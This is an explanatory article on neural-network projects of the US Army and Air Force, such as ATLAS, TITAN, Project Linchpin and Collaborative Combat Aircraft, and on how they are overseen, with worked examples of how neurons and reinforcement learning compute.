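# Neural-network projects of the US Army, Air Force and Navy, and how they are overseen

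## What a neural network is, and what overseeing one requires

The US Army, Air Force and Navy use or are developing neural networks that recognise targets, fly aircraft, search for mines and help plan operations. A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights learned from data, whereas conventional software follows rules written by a programmer. Military interest grew quickly after 2017, when the Department of Defense (which since September 2025 has also used "Department of War" as a secondary name) set up Project Maven to find objects in drone video. Much of the work is secret, and public information comes from official announcements, company press releases, audits, test reports and journalism. Announcements are weaker evidence than tests or audits because they state a project's aims without showing whether it met them.

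### Weights, layers and training

A network consists of many small units called artificial neurons. Each neuron takes in some numbers, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed curve. Suppose a neuron has two inputs: 0.9 for how hot a patch of an infrared image is, and 0.4 for how closely its texture resembles foliage. The weights are 2 and −1 and the bias is −0.5. Then:

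sum = (2 × 0.9) + (−1 × 0.4) − 0.5 = 0.9

A common curve is the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^(−sum)), which converts any number to one between 0 and 1. For a sum of 0.9, it gives an output of about 0.71, which heat raised and foliage lowered.

Neurons sit in layers, and the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next. Each neuron applies a nonlinear curve to its weighted sum, which keeps the stack of layers from reducing to a single weighted sum and lets later layers respond to combinations of the patterns found by earlier ones. In an image network, for example, early layers can respond to edges, later layers to shapes, and still later layers to something that behaves like "vehicle".

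The weights start as roughly random numbers, and training then adjusts them. For an image recogniser, people label thousands of pictures. The training software runs each picture through the network, compares the output with the label, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. If the patch above did contain a vehicle, the correct output was 1 and the neuron fell short by 0.29. Under a standard rule, each weight changes by that shortfall, times the input it multiplies, times a step size. The bias is treated as a weight on a constant input of 1. With a step size of 0.5, the first weight rises from 2 to 2.13, the second from −1 to −0.94, and the bias from −0.5 to −0.36. The neuron's output for the same patch is now about 0.77. In a network of many layers, a procedure called backpropagation calculates the adjustment for every weight, starting at the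 output and moving back. Training repeats these steps many times over the whole collection of pictures.

Operators usually see the result as a confidence score. When there are several classes, a final step converts the raw outputs into scores that add up to 1, such as 0.71 for tank, 0.22 for truck and 0.07 for bus. A score of 0.71 can be read as "right about seven times in ten" only if someone has checked the scores against images with known answers, and only for similar images. If the image shows a tractor and the network has no class for tractors, the scores for tank, truck and bus still add up to 1.

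### Why the numbers give no readable reason

An engineer who has the network's file can print every weight and every intermediate sum, but the printout would be hard to interpret. A small grey image of 100 by 100 pixels supplies 10,000 inputs, and if 1,000 neurons in the first layer each read all of them, that layer alone has ten million weights. The neurons in the middle layers also lack labels like "heat" and "foliage" in the example above, because training settled on whatever quantities reduced the error, and nobody chose what each neuron would measure.

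Those quantities often have no single meaning, because individual neurons often encode several unrelated concepts. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of attempts to reverse-engineer networks, lists this as a central obstacle. It also describes the research as limited to toy models or small fragments of larger networks, which is now too pessimistic. *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in LLaMA 3.1-8B-Instruct* (2026) summarises work in which researchers separated a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features with one meaning each, and then extracted roughly 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. But a list of features does not by itself explain why a network produced a particular output, and an analyst can use the features to build a plausible explanation that does not match the computation. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare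 and colleagues, 2026), as quoted in Computer Weekly, says the behaviour of general-purpose models is often hard to predict "even for developers".

Older automatic weapons, unlike neural networks, follow rules that a person can read. The Navy's Phalanx gun, which has defended ships against missiles since 1980, can open fire without a further command once its crew has set it to automatic. Its computer compares the speed, range and course of a radar track with fixed criteria. If the gun fires at the wrong thing, an investigator can look up which criteria the track met, and engineers can change them. The criteria may be badly chosen or may not suit a case nobody foresaw, but people can read them before an accident happens.

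Learned software is also hard to test with the usual methods for weapons. In its 2019 *AI Principles*, the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside advisers to the secretary of defense, called traditional test methods insufficient for some learned systems, especially those that keep learning in service. A system that keeps learning is no longer the version that passed the test. Freezing the weights before fielding prevents this, but the board thought even frozen networks need new methods of verification.

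### Recognisers, controllers and language models

The services use networks of three broad kinds, and each gives an overseer something different to check.

Recognisers take in camera images, radar returns or sonar echoes and put out a class, such as launcher, periscope or seabed mine, and a confidence score. Because each input has a right answer, testers can count misses and false alarms. They can also reduce one at the expense of the other by changing the score at which the software raises an alert. The best-known military platform with this function is the Maven Smart System, which the CDAO, the Pentagon's central AI office, describes on its website as built for "real-time object detection". The platform, built by the company Palantir, also serves command and control and combines intelligence from many sources (Vincent, 2026, *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after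 Trump-ordered rebrand*). A recogniser may be only one of many parts in such a system, in which case its error rate accounts for only part of the system's.

Controllers are networks that steer something, such as an aircraft. Developers commonly train them by reinforcement learning. The network tries actions in a simulator, a formula awards points for the results, and training shifts the weights towards actions that earned more points. In a simulated dogfight, the formula might award points for getting behind the opponent and deduct points for hitting the ground. There is no labelled right answer for each movement of the stick, so testers have to judge whole flights. They also have to check whether the formula rewarded what the pilots wanted and whether the simulator resembled real flight.

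A system can be autonomous without a learned controller, a distinction the Defense Innovation Board also drew. In November 2026 the company Near Earth Autonomy flew a converted Black Hawk helicopter with an autonomous pilot that it described as "deterministic" in a press release reposted by Soldier Systems (2026). A deterministic system always produces the same outputs from the same inputs. A neural network with frozen weights can do this too, so the description does not show whether the aircraft uses one. Public accounts of military autonomy often leave this unclear.

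Language models, the third kind, learn to predict the next fragment of text from very large collections of writing. In December 2025 the Pentagon introduced GenAI.mil, a hub that gives its staff access to commercial models. A model used to summarise reports or draft plans is a decision-support system, meaning software that ranks, recommends or summarises while a person makes the decision. There is rarely one correct plan, so errors are harder to count. If an officer asks the model why it recommended a course of action, its explanation is also predicted text and is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the recommendation.

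### Explainability, traceability and accountability

Discussions of military AI often run three different demands together.

Explainability is the degree to which a person can learn why a system gave a particular output. For example, an analyst watching drone video might see a box around a lorry labelled "missile launcher". A tool that highlights the pixels that most influenced the label might show that the lorry's long shadow influenced it more than the lorry's shape did, and the analyst could then discount the label. The Defense Innovation Board wanted the level of explanation to depend on the mission, with little or none where no life, well-being or property is at risk and more where lives are at stake. It expected systems to make good recommendations that look unorthodox to people, and thought officers would not trust these without seeing some of the logic behind them.

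A system is traceable if an outsider can use its records to reconstruct how it was built, tested and used. If an underwater drone's sonar recogniser missed a mine, for example, investigators could use good records to establish which version of the network was aboard, that its training data came almost entirely from sandy bottoms, and that the Navy had sent it to a muddy one. They could do this without knowing what any neuron computed. The board's proposals included data sheets setting out how people collected and labelled a dataset and what uses it suits, logs of who used a system and for what purpose, and regular tests with invented cases to build a history of how the system behaves. It also noted that small drones have little power or storage to spare for logs.

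Accountability means that an identified person or body must answer for a system's results and can face consequences. If a commander orders a strike on the lorry and it turns out to have carried civilians, the commander, the official who approved the software, the contractor or the state might have to answer for it. The Defense Innovation Board described layers of accountability, the first covering the people with authority over design, purchase, testing and training, and the second covering commanders and operators during hostilities. After the fighting, individuals are subject to military justice and the United States bears responsibility under international law. The board also noted that the government indemnifies some contractors against claims by third parties, which may encourage them to take more risk.

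A service can meet one of these demands without meeting the others. It might keep perfect records of a network that nobody can explain, or name a responsible officer who has neither records nor explanations to go on. The second case is more worrying because, according to the board, commanders can fairly answer for a system only if they had appropriate information about its behaviour, training in its use and awareness of the situation. Accountability therefore depends on records and explanations, even though a regulation can formally assign it without them.

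### The five principles of 2020

The board's work led to formal policy. In February 2020 the Department of Defense, in *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, committed itself to AI that is:

- responsible: personnel exercise appropriate judgment and care, and remain responsible for development, deployment and use;
- equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias;
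- traceable: relevant personnel have an appropriate understanding of the technology, with "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation";
- reliable: each system has well-defined uses, and testing covers its safety, security and effectiveness within them throughout its life;
- governable: people can disengage or deactivate a system that shows unintended behaviour.

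Explainability is not one of the principles. The board had treated it under reliability, as one possible way to verify a network. The traceable principle concerns understanding the technology, how developers built it and how it operates, and a programme could satisfy that principle without being able to explain a single output.

The department also changed the board's text before adopting it. The board wanted human beings to remain responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems, but the adopted version leaves out "outcomes". Perhaps the drafters thought that outcomes followed from the rest, but that word mattered most for establishing who answers for a network's errors. The department also extended the duty of understanding from "technical experts" to "relevant personnel", which can include operators and commanders.

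The principles cover both combat and office software. They apply alongside Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. In 2021 the department issued six Responsible AI tenets meant to put the principles into practice. The web page for the 2020 announcement now carries a notice that it belongs to a historical collection and may be outdated, but this notice does not repeal the principles.

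### Who starts and runs the projects

The Army, Air Force and Navy each run their own laboratories and buying offices, and no single office is in charge of all military neural networks. Most systems intended for a particular aircraft, vehicle or ship begin or end in these laboratories and offices. The services also reorganise often. According to an Army release reposted by Soldier Systems, in October 2026 the Army chose its Futures and Concepts Command to become the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command, which is to absorb several research and experimentation bodies and support a new acquisition executive for autonomy.

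The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays for earlier and riskier research that the services may later adopt. It ran the Defense Department's main research programme on explainable AI. Intelligence agencies develop neural networks as well as use them. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, took over much of Project Maven's image-recognition work in 2023.

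The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, or CDAO, is supposed to coordinate these efforts. *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)*, a 2025 Congressional Research Service report, describes how its place in the department has changed. Its predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, was set up in 2018 under the department's chief information officer to coordinate AI projects worth more than $15 million a year. The CDAO replaced it in 2022 and reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense. Its duties included leading policy on data and AI and spreading proven tools across the department. In August 2025 the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, moved it below the under secretary for research and engineering, which the Congressional Research Service calls "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led the Joint Artificial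 Intelligence Center, said the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority, while supporters argued that it would bring laboratory work and fielding closer together.

In January 2026 the Department of War's *Overhaul of the DoW's Innovation Ecosystem* grouped the CDAO with DARPA and several other technology bodies under one under secretary, Emil Michael. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the CDAO 30 days to define measures of how fast the department's leading AI projects reach users, with reports at least monthly after that, according to the department's *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

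On 13 November 2026 the department renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), which draws on the official release. A September executive order had required federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Cameron Stanley, who became chief digital and artificial intelligence officer in January, still leads the office. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes, solicitations and partnerships continue. Vincent notes that the new term did not change any regulation on AI or mark a technical advance.

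The office did become less open about itself. By late November its website named only Stanley and his principal deputy, Andy Mapes, though earlier versions had listed other officials. An anonymous source told Vincent that Army Colonel Molly Solsbury no longer directed the Maven Smart System. Pentagon spokespersons would not confirm who did.

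## Army projects on the public record

The Army has announced many AI projects but rarely specifies what kind of software they contain. Its usual terms, "AI" and "machine learning", cover neural networks but also other methods, such as decision trees, which sort cases by a series of yes-or-no tests learned from data. "Deep learning" refers to neural networks with many layers, and "transformer" refers to the neural-network design behind most language models.

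### From an infrared image to the gunner's decision

The Army wants the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS) to do much of the searching and aiming that tank crews do. On an M1 Abrams, the commander scans for threats, picks one and can turn the turret towards it. The gunner puts the target in the crosshairs, chooses a weapon, enters the ammunition type into the ballistic computer, measures the range with a laser and fires.

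Two Army laboratories, the C5ISR Center (which works on sensors and communications) and the Armaments Center, develop ATLAS together. In *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, the caption to an official video, Thompson (2020) wrote that the system lets crews engage three targets in the time they would normally need for one. Thompson gave no measurement to support this claim, so it is best read as an aim.

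Breaking Defense (2020) sent a reporter to try ATLAS at Aberdeen Proving Ground, Maryland, in October 2020, when the project was less than two years old. An infrared camera first records heat as a grid of numbers, 327,680 of them in a common frame size of 640 by 512 pixels. Public accounts do not describe the design of the ATLAS recogniser, but a typical detection network passes these numbers through its layers and outputs boxes, each with a position, a class and a confidence score. The software then removes duplicate boxes around the same object and any box that scores below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.6, for example, the gunner's screen would show a truck scored at 0.83 and a group of soldiers at 0.64, but not a half-hidden tank at 0.52.

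ATLAS showed its detections as still close-ups down the left edge of a touchscreen, next to live infrared video. When a visiting reporter switched off a safety and tapped one of the pictures, an unmanned turret 20 yards away swung its 50mm cannon towards that target. For infantry, the fire-control software chose a burst of shells that explode in the air at points fitted to the shape of the formation, and for a vehicle it recommended a single armour-piercing round. Firing required pressing one more button, which the Army had disabled for the visit.

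The gunner therefore still decides which target to engage and whether to fire. That day's targets included a real pick-up truck as well as dummy soldiers and vehicles. A recogniser can correctly label a truck without establishing who is driving it, so the gunner has to judge that, perhaps from only a small picture and in a few seconds. The gunner also has no close-up of the tank that scored 0.52. John Graybeal, a psychologist at the C5ISR Center, described the software in 2021 as searching the scene alongside the soldier. That arrangement would catch such a tank only if the soldier keeps searching too.

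The Army hoped to go further and have one person do the work of both commander and gunner. The Breaking Defense reporter doubted that this was wise, because drones, aircraft and satellites now send a vehicle so much information that someone may be needed just to make sense of it. The developers also planned an algorithm to rank the detected targets by threat, another judgment that would move from the crew to software.

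By the time of the visit, 44 soldiers had tried the interface, none with live ammunition. In the latest public trial, in November 2022, soldiers tested an ATLAS prototype on an Abrams during Project Convergence, an Army experiment in California. Tank commanders still had to select the target, the weapon and the ammunition, according to The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System*.

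In August 2025 the C5ISR Center and DARPA were also adding target recognition to small drones, whose operators had to search the video by eye (U.S. Army, *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS*, 2025). In exercises at Fort Carson, Colorado, later that year, the 4th Infantry Division trained models to go through sensor data and nominate targets. The commander reviewed the nominations and decided whether to order fire (Heininger, *Army teams with industry to refine AI potential supporting command and control*, 2025).

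### Project Linchpin: building and updating models

A target recogniser needs new versions as enemies change their equipment and the Army changes its sensors. One official told DefenseScoop (2023) that "true machine learning" is "almost never done". Project Linchpin is the Army's attempt to build shared infrastructure for this work, so that each weapons programme does not have to build its own. The Army announced it in October 2022, about six weeks after starting it. Col. Christopher Anderson, whose office ran the project, said the Army had a large store of intelligence data and a supply of algorithms but "lacked a pipeline" between them and the equipment that would use them (DefenseScoop, *Army intel office launches Project Linchpin to enable digital 'fuel and ammo'*).

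*Project Linchpin* (Patel and Anderson, 2024), a briefing, describes how the Army develops and updates models for its sensor stations. The Army collects sensor data, which is labelled by people and automated tools. Developers then use the data to train models in a secure environment. Testers measure each model's performance and check it for tampering, including "Trojans", hidden behaviours that an attacker can plant during training. A model that passes is sent over cloud or battlefield networks to the software in each sensor station. Data from its use is sent back to improve the next version.

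The plan also called for each model to have a model card, a short document that usually describes the model's purpose, training data and test results. The project's four design principles included "traceability" and the ability to replace a model without rebuilding the system around it. The briefing shows that the Army intended to keep such records, but not whether it did.

Much of this had not yet happened in April 2024. Patel and Anderson called Linchpin the Army's first "program of record" for AI, meaning an established programme with its own place in the budget, but it had only entered the planning phase the previous November. Its labelling partnership with the CDAO had produced more than a million labels. Patel and Anderson marked cloud storage and computing power as "highly desired". The first contracts were small. Booz Allen Hamilton and Red Hat shared $2 million in September 2023,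 according to DefenseScoop. More money came through the Army's small-business programme, which invested nearly $10 million in related companies in fiscal 2024 and expected to award $45 million the following year.

The Program Executive Office for Intelligence, Electronic Warfare and Sensors runs Linchpin, according to official sources and European Security & Defence's *The Pentagon's new Project Linchpin* (2025). Accounts of who runs it differ, mainly because so many organisations take part. The 2025 article also calls Linchpin a collaboration between Army Futures Command's AI centre, the Army's research laboratories and the CDAO. *Accelerating the Army's AI Strategy* (Volkwine and Lusher, 2024) places it under the office's project manager for intelligence systems and analytics, a post Anderson then held. The Futures Command centre and the laboratories supplied staff, and the CDAO was a partner.

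Task Force Lima was a Pentagon-wide body, though people sometimes describe it as an Army one. Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks set it up under the CDAO in August 2023 to study generative AI across the department.

The arrangement for Linchpin has since changed. In October 2025 Brig. Gen. Kevin Chaney, the new head of the intelligence and sensors office, said the Army would probably rename the project "AI and ML tools" (Minadeo, 2025, *Project Linchpin undergoing revamp, name change to match NGC2 advances*). The Army planned to fold it into Next Generation Command and Control, a data network for commanders. By December Anderson was project manager for data and AI in the office responsible for communications and networks. In July 2026 the Army declared the command network ready to spread across the force, but it is unclear from public accounts how much of Linchpin remains in it.

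### TITAN: target recommendations for long-range weapons

The Tactical Intelligence Targeting Access Node, or TITAN, is a vehicle-mounted ground station. It takes in images and intercepted signals from satellites, aircraft, drones and ground sensors, and recommends targets for artillery and missiles. The programme dates from 2021, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Palantir to Build Prototypes for Army's First AI-Defined Targeting Station*. Palantir and Raytheon first developed competing prototypes, and in March 2024 the Army awarded Palantir $178.4 million to build ten more.

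TITAN is going into production. In late summer 2026 the Army ordered eight more stations over 18 months from Palantir and the defence company Anduril, for a combined $192 million, according to DefenseScoop's *Army's TITAN platform moving into production phase with $192M delivery award*. Palantir had already delivered the ten prototypes. Officials have estimated that the Army might eventually buy 100 to 150 stations, according to Defense News's *Palantir delivers first 2 next-gen targeting systems to Army* (2025).

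Maj. Dell Barnes, a product manager for TITAN, compared an analyst's job to finding one needle in a basket of needles. Ten years ago the analyst would have had to look at every needle. TITAN filters out those that do not match and presents those with a "higher probability". The analyst approves or rejects each target before it goes to a unit that can strike it, and a commander then decides whether to attack.

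But Barnes also said there would always be a human "on the loop", which usually means the system can run by itself within set limits while a person watches and can step in. That is weaker than requiring a person to approve every target, though his description of the analyst as the "approving authority" suggests he meant the stronger arrangement. The two need different safeguards because an analyst who only supervises has to notice an error in time to stop it, while one who must approve each target can stop it by not approving. In both cases, the analyst may never see what the filter removed.

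The Army tested TITAN in the Mojave Desert in July 2026, at another Project Convergence exercise. Officials said that combining images with intercepted signals had made targeting more accurate, but DefenseScoop's report of their comments includes no figures. Asked what still needed improvement, Col. Jonathan Lipscomb, the project manager, talked about tactics and changing the culture so that units accept what the technology produces. More acceptance would help if the recommendations are reliable, but would otherwise worsen automation bias, the tendency to accept software's output despite evidence that should raise doubts.

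### Finding explosive hazards

The C5ISR Center is also testing sensors and software that look for explosive hazards, in its Ground-based Multi-Mission Payload project. The equipment is mounted on a vehicle or a robot dog, scans the ground, and classifies and reports threats, according to GovCon Wire's *5 Army AI Initiatives Transforming Soldier Safety, Training, Cyber Defense & Acquisition* (2026). The article does not give a start date or explain what soldiers do with a report. A missed mine can kill, which makes it a much more serious error than a false alarm that only delays soldiers.

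The project was still at the prototype stage in 2026. The team planned to build a demonstrator that would work on several platforms and to run further tests in extreme temperatures and humidity. Kendall Johnson, the project's technical lead, said the Army owns the software's architecture and can add "the best algorithms from any source, at any time". Adding algorithms this way would let the Army respond quickly to a new type of mine, but test results for one algorithm do not carry over to its replacement.

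### Project ARIA and the "model armory"

Project ARIA (Army Rapid Implementation of Artificial Intelligence) brings in commercial companies to build tools within months. It grew out of a September 2025 exercise where Army Secretary Daniel Driscoll put operational problems to executives from about 20 companies. The Army announced its launch on 5 March 2026, although *Army leaders seeking new nominations for AI-enabled solutions through Project ARIA* (Song, 2026) had described it as already established in January. David Fitzgerald, the deputy under secretary of the Army, leads the project.

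ARIA has three teams. Team Gray is automating parts of the budget process, and Team Yellowstone is using AI to predict maintenance needs and manage parts, starting at Anniston Army Depot in Alabama. Fitzgerald said one budget tool gathered in a few minutes information that had taken three resource managers about two weeks, and was "probably a little more accurate". He was promoting the tool, and his claim is based on a single comparison with no published method.

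Team Black is building the "model armory", a library from which soldiers draw AI models as they would draw weapons from an arms room. In *Army's Project ARIA seeks to accelerate AI adoption across the force* (Federal News Network), Fitzgerald described how it might work. A user could ask for a vision model that looks for particular friendly or enemy vehicles in a particular region and in the current weather. The model would then stay in the armory for other units to adapt. The company webAI is helping to build the infrastructure for assessing models and delivering them to units without a cloud connection. Fitzgerald expected all three teams to deliver full capability within a year.

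The armory would let soldiers in the field do some of the developer's work. For example, a unit in a desert might adjust a vehicle recogniser with local images and return it, and a unit in a forest might then adapt that version. The forest unit's model would differ from the one the Army first assessed, possibly in ways that neither unit noticed. To investigate a mistake, the Army would need a record of both changes and of who approved them. Public descriptions of the armory do not specify who would test an adapted model before a unit relies on it.

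### Which projects use neural networks

COA-GPT is an experimental planning tool from the Army Research Laboratory. Its name stands for "Course Of Action Generative Pre-trained Transformer", and a transformer is a type of neural network. Staff draw their intentions on a shared map, and the software generates possible plans for them to compare. The laboratory tried it at an exercise in July 2026, after more than four years of work with the Army's command-and-control specialists, according to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. The developers hope to cut planning from hours or days to seconds.

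For the other projects, the answer depends on how specific the public descriptions are.

| Project | Terms used publicly | Neural network? |
|---|---|---|
| COA-GPT | "Transformer" | Yes |
| Linchpin | "Deep/reinforcement learning", among other tasks | Infrastructure intended partly for neural networks |
| ATLAS | "Machine-learning algorithms", object detection | Very likely, but unconfirmed |
| ARIA | "Agentic AI", "computer vision model" | Very likely, but unconfirmed |
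| TITAN | "AI and machine learning" | Likely for some functions, but unconfirmed |
| Explosive-hazard payload | "AI-enabled software" | Unclear |

The "very likely" entries are marked that way because nearly all modern image detectors and AI agents use neural networks. TITAN also takes algorithms from Linchpin and other government sources, so it probably contains several kinds of software.

### Why nobody owns the whole model

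The Army has traditionally organised its buying offices around platforms such as vehicles and aircraft. Two offices managed ground systems, two managed air systems and several managed command and control, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up*. Each office wrote requirements for its own systems without rules for making them work together, so the units that received them had to integrate them.

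This suits a gun better than a model, which may run on many platforms and depend on data from all of them. Even the ATLAS demonstration combined a recogniser from two laboratories, a separate fire-control project, a Northrop Grumman gun and a General Dynamics chassis. In TITAN, a model might come from an intelligence agency, be adjusted to Army needs through Linchpin, and run in software that Palantir assembled. If it then mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, the cause could be the original training data, the adjustment, the sensor or how the screen displayed the score. Each office could show that its own part worked as specified, even if nobody in the Army had tested all the parts together.

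To bring these responsibilities together, the Army began grouping programmes under six portfolio acquisition executives in October 2025. Each was to be a "single, accountable leader", according to an official quoted in the U.S. Army's *Army revolutionizes acquisition process to deliver warfighting capabilities faster*. The executives report to one superior on what the Army needs and to another on buying it. In February 2026 the Army added a Mission Autonomy office to work with every portfolio. The executive for aircraft presided at its opening ceremony, but in May the Army decided to move the office to a different portfolio, Breaking Defense (2026) reported.

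### The guidance of 1 October 2026

Acting Army Secretary Adam Telle ordered a larger change on 1 October 2026, the day after Hegseth announced plans for a four-star Autonomous Warfare Command covering all the services. In a memo, Telle called for one portfolio acquisition executive for autonomy, with sole authority over buying the Army's priority autonomous systems, according to Military Times' *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare* (2026). He wanted the Army to prioritize buying and fielding several types of system by fiscal 2028, including artillery and missiles, combat vehicles, supply boats, machines that clear obstacles, and reconnaissance and targeting systems. He also told Army staff to work out how to fit autonomous systems into at least six kinds of unit, and to add drone and robotics specialists wherever they apply.

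The same memo created the Futures and Autonomous Systems Command. The new command will take over the work of the Combat Capabilities Development Command, the parent of the laboratories behind ATLAS, the explosive-hazard payload and COA-GPT. Its first projects include an autonomous artillery battery in I Corps, an armoured reconnaissance company in III Corps and an obstacle-breaching company in V Corps, according to Defense Daily's *LaNeve Redesignates Army's FCC To Be New Futures and Autonomous Systems Command*. The corps are to test the equipment and recommend how to use it.

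The published descriptions do not make clear what the Army means by an "autonomous" artillery battery, or which of the systems will use neural networks. The launchers might drive and reload themselves while soldiers choose every target, or the battery might select targets without further human action, which would make it an autonomous weapon system.

The Army closed a 600-member experimental drone battalion in Europe after less than a year, and a bipartisan group of lawmakers objected. Maj. Gen. Christopher Norrie, the acting commander of US Army forces in Europe and Africa, defended spreading drones across all units, not just specialist ones, as a way to learn faster, according to Military Times' *LaNeve to industry* (2026). Wider use would give developers more data on how the software fails, if units record the failures and report them.

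Telle's memo did not settle whether the Mission Autonomy office will move under the new executive, and the Army could not explain how its new command will relate to the command Hegseth plans. The new executive's authority also covers buying priority autonomous systems, which may not include the decision-support software in TITAN or the models in ARIA's armory. If the Army loads a model from one of those projects into an autonomous vehicle, responsibility could still be split between the office that built the model and the office that bought the vehicle.

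## Air Force projects on the public record

The Air Force deliberately separates a vehicle from the model inside it. It buys the airframes of its new uncrewed combat jets under one set of contracts and the software that makes their tactical choices under another. The Army may end up with the same split by default. The Air Force also tests learned flight controllers on modified F-16s and works with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on research that has included navigation and radar images.

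### Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA) are uncrewed jets that will fly with crewed fighters such as the F-35. The programme drew on Skyborg, an earlier Air Force Research Laboratory project. In April 2024 the Air Force gave General Atomics and Anduril contracts to design, build and test prototypes, and in June 2026 it ordered both types into production, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production*. The General Atomics aircraft is the FQ-42 Vengeance and Anduril's is the FQ-44 Fury. Prototypes have names starting with Y, as in YFQ-42A.

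The Air Force wants more aircraft in the air for less money, without a pilot in each one. A CCA might carry extra missiles, jam enemy radar or scout ahead. Col. Timothy Helfrich, who runs the programme, said each would cost at most about a third as much as an F-35, or roughly $30 million, but the actual price is classified. The Air Force's June announcement, *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*, gave a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 eventually. In September Air Force Secretary Troy Meink set a goal of at least 500 by 2032, according to Báo Mới's *Không quân Mỹ đặt mục tiêu có ít nhất 500 UAV* (2026).

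A person directs a CCA by giving it a task, such as intercepting a particular aircraft, and the software works out how to fly the jet. The U.S. Air Force's briefing slides, *Collaborative Combat Aircraft*, describe the jets as "battle managed" rather than "flown". The person might be a fighter pilot who assigns the task on a tablet, which also shows whether the jet is carrying it out. Lt. Col. Matthew Jensen commands the unit working out how to use the aircraft. In a panel discussion, Air & Space Forces Association's *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force* (2026), he said that managing them currently puts a high mental load on the pilot, though he expects better software to reduce it. Until then, a pilot who is also flying a fighter may have little attention left for checking what a CCA is doing.

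The YFQ-44A fired an AIM-120 air-to-air missile over the Mojave Desert in July 2026. The YFQ-42 followed in November, firing from its internal weapons bay, D'Urso (2026) reported in *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay*. The Air Force calls these live-fire tests, but both targets were digital. An Air Force spokesperson said the July missile was inert, according to Stassis (2026) in *Air Force completes first-ever CCA live-fire test with Anduril YFQ-44A*. The tests showed that the aircraft could carry out an order to fire, but not that their software could tell an enemy aircraft from a friendly one.

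### Why the software comes separately

Helfrich divides a CCA's software into two parts. Flight autonomy keeps the aircraft flying safely and is closely tied to the airframe. Mission autonomy supplies the tactics, or "what the pilot generally brings to the fight". A government-owned set of interface rules, the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, should let mission software from any supplier run on either airframe.

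In February 2026, Shield AI's Hivemind software flew Anduril's aircraft through a series of test tasks. Control then switched in mid-air to Anduril's own mission software, which flew the same tasks. An Anduril engineer gave this account in Aerospace America's *Air Force Pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from Concept to Combat Readiness* (2026). FlightGlobal reports that the General Atomics prototype has flown with Sidekick, from Collins Aerospace.

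The Air Force can buy mission software for the programme from any of six companies over the next six years. Three of them (Anduril, Collins and Shield AI) have contracts for a first six-month round of competition. The Air Force plans to choose a main supplier by summer 2027. It will pay the full licence fee only if the software gives operators a useful combat capability.

This lets the Air Force drop a supplier whose software performs poorly. It also makes testing harder, because flights with one company's software provide little evidence of how another's will behave. Jensen hopes that pilots will eventually report a fault after a flight and get a corrected version the next morning. Correcting a learned controller can change its behaviour in situations unrelated to the fault, and one night leaves little time to look for such changes.

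The shared interface is an obvious place to record the mission software's requests and the flight software's actions. After an accident, those records could help investigators determine which supplier's product failed. It is unclear from the Air Force's announcements whether the Air Force requires such records.

### How reinforcement learning trains a flight controller

Some of the Air Force's experimental piloting software uses neural networks trained by reinforcement learning. At Eglin Air Force Base in Florida, testers fly two XQ-58 drones as stand-ins for Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). Maj. Trent McMullen, one of the testers, said the software agents on board ranged from scripted rules to deep reinforcement learning, according to Aerospace America.

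Training starts in a simulator, because an untrained network would keep crashing the aircraft. Perhaps ten times a second, the simulator gives the network a state, a list of numbers such as the aircraft's speed, height and bank angle and its opponent's distance and direction. The network converts the state into an action, such as a position for the stick and throttle. The simulator then uses the equations of flight to calculate where both aircraft will be a tenth of a second later. A formula written by the developers gives the network a reward for the result, and the cycle repeats with the new state.

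Good moves in air combat often pay off late. The training software therefore judges an action by its return, the sum of all the rewards that follow it, with later rewards counting for less:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the first reward, r₂ the next, and γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 chosen by the developers. Suppose the network has to choose between a hard turn and a gentle one. The hard turn first loses speed (−1), then gains nothing (0), and then puts the aircraft behind its opponent (+10). The gentle turn earns 1 point at each step. With γ at 0.9:

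hard turn = −1 + (0.9 × 0) + (0.81 × 10) = 7.1

gentle turn = 1 + (0.9 × 1) + (0.81 × 1) = 2.71

If the network initially chose each turn half the time, its average return was about 4.9. The hard turn did 2.2 better than average and the gentle turn 2.2 worse, so training should make the hard turn more likely in that state. Under a common rule, each trial shifts the sum feeding the network's output by the product of a step size, the return's difference from the average, and the probability that the network would have chosen the other turn. With a step size of 0.1, each trial shifts the sum by 0.1 × 2.2 × 0.5 = 0.11 in favour of the hard turn. One trial of each turn therefore moves the sum from 0 to 0.22, and the sigmoid curve converts this to a probability of about 0.55 for the hard turn.

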